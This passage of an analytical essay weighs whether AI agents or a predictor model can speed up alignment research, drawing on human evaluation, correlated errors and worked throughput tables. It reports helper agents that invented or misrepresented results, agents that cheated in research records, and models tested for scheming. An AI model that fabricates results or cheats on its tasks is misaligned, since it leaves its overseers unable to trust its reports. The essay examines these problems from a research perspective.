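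He also assumes that people will have to judge whether a formalisation captures the original concern. A researcher could define deceptive alignment precisely enough to write a test for it and still be testing the wrong thing. An AI can suggest 20 definitions, but a person has to choose among them. Africa expects this kind of help to make researchers about twice as fast, with no great leap within 18 months. The best counterargument, which he takes seriously, is that good judgement may just be the result of a lot of reasoning and search, which AI could master quite suddenly. In Kirgis and colleagues' trial, the agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but the agents judged badly which to pursue.

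His third premise is that research is stuck at this step. His team says in three of its five research agendas that it hasn't found the right precise questions. But five agendas from one team are a small sample, and Africa calls the quantitative evidence on formalisation thin. The study by Kirgis and colleagues isn't fully independent support for his view, because he co-wrote it and reviewed one of its two papers.

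### Institutions as a limit

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that structural barriers are the main bottleneck in alignment research and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. It disputes what it calls the "big" claim, which is that AI capabilities limit the productivity of alignment research, so that productivity will rise along with the risks. Some researchers and forecasters conclude from this claim that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

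The code-review delays at Anthropic and the pauses at OpenAI show organisations failing to keep up with their own agents. If a company needs a year to recruit and train people who can judge alignment research, better agents won't help much during a six-month critical period. A defender of the big claim could reply that companies can prepare in advance and that more capable AI could take over some of the judging, but this is convincing only if companies start preparing early or the AI's judgement turns out to be good.

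Both plans face this limit. A predictor needs fewer people to judge a flood of results, but it needs more people to produce them.

### Errors that many results share

Bowkis and colleagues argue that many of the results agents produce may later turn out to be wrong, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. They start from the claim that safety assessments depend on judgements that people often get wrong. Scientists have often corrected such mistakes later, as physicists did when experiments and relativity forced them to abandon the idea that light travelled through an ether. But it may be too late to correct a safety assessment once a dangerous model is in use.

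The next step in the argument is that agents' errors are harder to find than people's. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer thinks to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested. The best reply is that other AI systems can help look for errors. In Kirgis and colleagues' trial, the researchers found five cases of the main agent's helpers inventing or misrepresenting results, and the main agent caught all five.

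Agents' errors may also be correlated, because the agents share training data and often the same weights. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a model isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how models behave. If the theory has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, there is the same chance that all ten papers fail. If the papers relied on ten unrelated theories, each with a one-in-five chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten fail would be about one in ten million.

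A standard formula shows what this does to throughput. If the errors of any two results have correlation ρ, then n results are worth as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, ten results are worth 2.7 independent ones, and a thousand are worth 3.3. A team that used agents to produce a hundred times as many results would therefore gain less than one independent result.

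The formula assumes that all the results address the same question, so it doesn't apply to twenty unrelated projects. People's errors are correlated too, and so are a predictor's, since every query goes to the same model. A team could reduce the correlation by using different models and methods. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which people would have time to check. Another agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies, and its accuracy would measure how good they are. This could save many hours of reading, but it wouldn't remove an error that all the original studies shared.

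### Starting with research that is easier to check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*, because he thinks agents can start with work that people are good at judging. He distinguishes three kinds of research: work that aims to raise a number, "normal science", and conceptual research. People who disagree about what an experiment means in normal science can run another one, whereas in conceptual research they can only think and argue.

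Carlsmith's first premise is that people have a good record of evaluating normal science, and that much of alignment research is normal science. The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' trial did rate their confidence in their judgements at 4 and 5 out of 5. But the reviewers' ability to recognise bad research didn't make the agents produce good research, and the reviewing took days.

Carlsmith's second premise is that automated empirical research can help with the rest. Agents could run huge numbers of experiments on ways to check difficult work, such as having one AI criticise another's argument, and people could then use the best methods on conceptual research. The main objection is that these experiments need questions with known answers, but the methods have to work on questions without them. Carlsmith acknowledges that such experiments are harder to run in fields like philosophy, where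 people agree less on what counts as good work.

He also points out that people could let the agents keep working while they evaluate the research, and intervene only when they find a problem. This saves clock time but no human hours, and if they find a mistake in an early result, everything the agents have since built on it may be worthless.

### What a predictor could save

Looking things up is the easiest part of research to hand over. The agents' literature reviews impressed both reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' trial, and a predictor that can explain its answers might review literature equally well. But this would save only a small part of the total hours.

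Framing the problem is harder to hand over to a predictor, which needs a precise claim to assign a probability to. People therefore have to do much of the framing before they first query it. The predictor could still help them discard tests that can't distinguish a deceptive model from an honest one.

The AI reviewer that Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents is the closest thing to a trial of a predictor as a judge of research. Like a predictor, it only took in a finished paper and returned an assessment. Its reviews included most of the human experts' main criticisms, including that the traits were hand-picked, but gave them no more weight than minor complaints. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether it would have accepted a good one. Running it on the two human-written papers would be an easy first test.

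People also still have work to do when AI helps them find cheating. Li and colleagues asked eight models to find the commands used to cheat in 169 records of agents' research. A typical record contained 264 commands, only one of which was used to cheat. The best model, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of the cheating commands on average, and 70% of the commands it flagged were actually cheating.

Predictions about questions without observable outcomes are even harder to check. Bowkis and colleagues discuss training a model to predict the results of alignment experiments, hoping it will also learn to predict whether another model will scheme after release. They warn that this training can be no better than the experiments it uses. People would still have to spend time deciding whether to accept the prediction.

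To compare the two plans, imagine a project without an automatic score that takes 30 hours of framing, 30 hours of coding and experiments, and 20 hours of judging. Suppose half of the results hold up if people do the work, but only a quarter if agents do. Advice from an AI halves the framing time, as Africa expects. If the team uses an AI reviewer, it passes 80% of the sound results and 20% of the unsound ones on to people. The table shows what five researchers could do in 800 hours a month.

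| | Human hours per attempt | Attempts per month | Results that stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 80 | 10 | 5 |
| Predictor saves 5 hours of looking things up | 75 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Predictor halves framing | 65 | 12.3 | 6.2 |
| Agents | 50 | 16 | 4 |
| Agents, with advice on framing | 35 | 22.9 | 5.7 |
| Agents, with advice and an AI reviewer | 22 | 36.4 | 7.3 |

In the earlier example, agents finished over five times as many projects as people with a predictor. Here, agents without advice produce fewer results that hold up than people working alone do. Agents given advice on framing overtake people with the predictor only if more than about 27% of the agents' results hold up.

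The AI reviewer helps the agents because it saves people from judging many bad results. It would slightly reduce the output of people who use the predictor, because it would reject a fifth of their sound results, each of which took them 45 hours. So on this kind of work, a good predictor might be more useful for filtering agents' results than for advising human researchers.

All of this assumes that agents' results are half as likely to stand as people's. If they were equally likely to stand, agents with advice on framing would produce 11.4 such results a month, nearly twice as many as people with the predictor.
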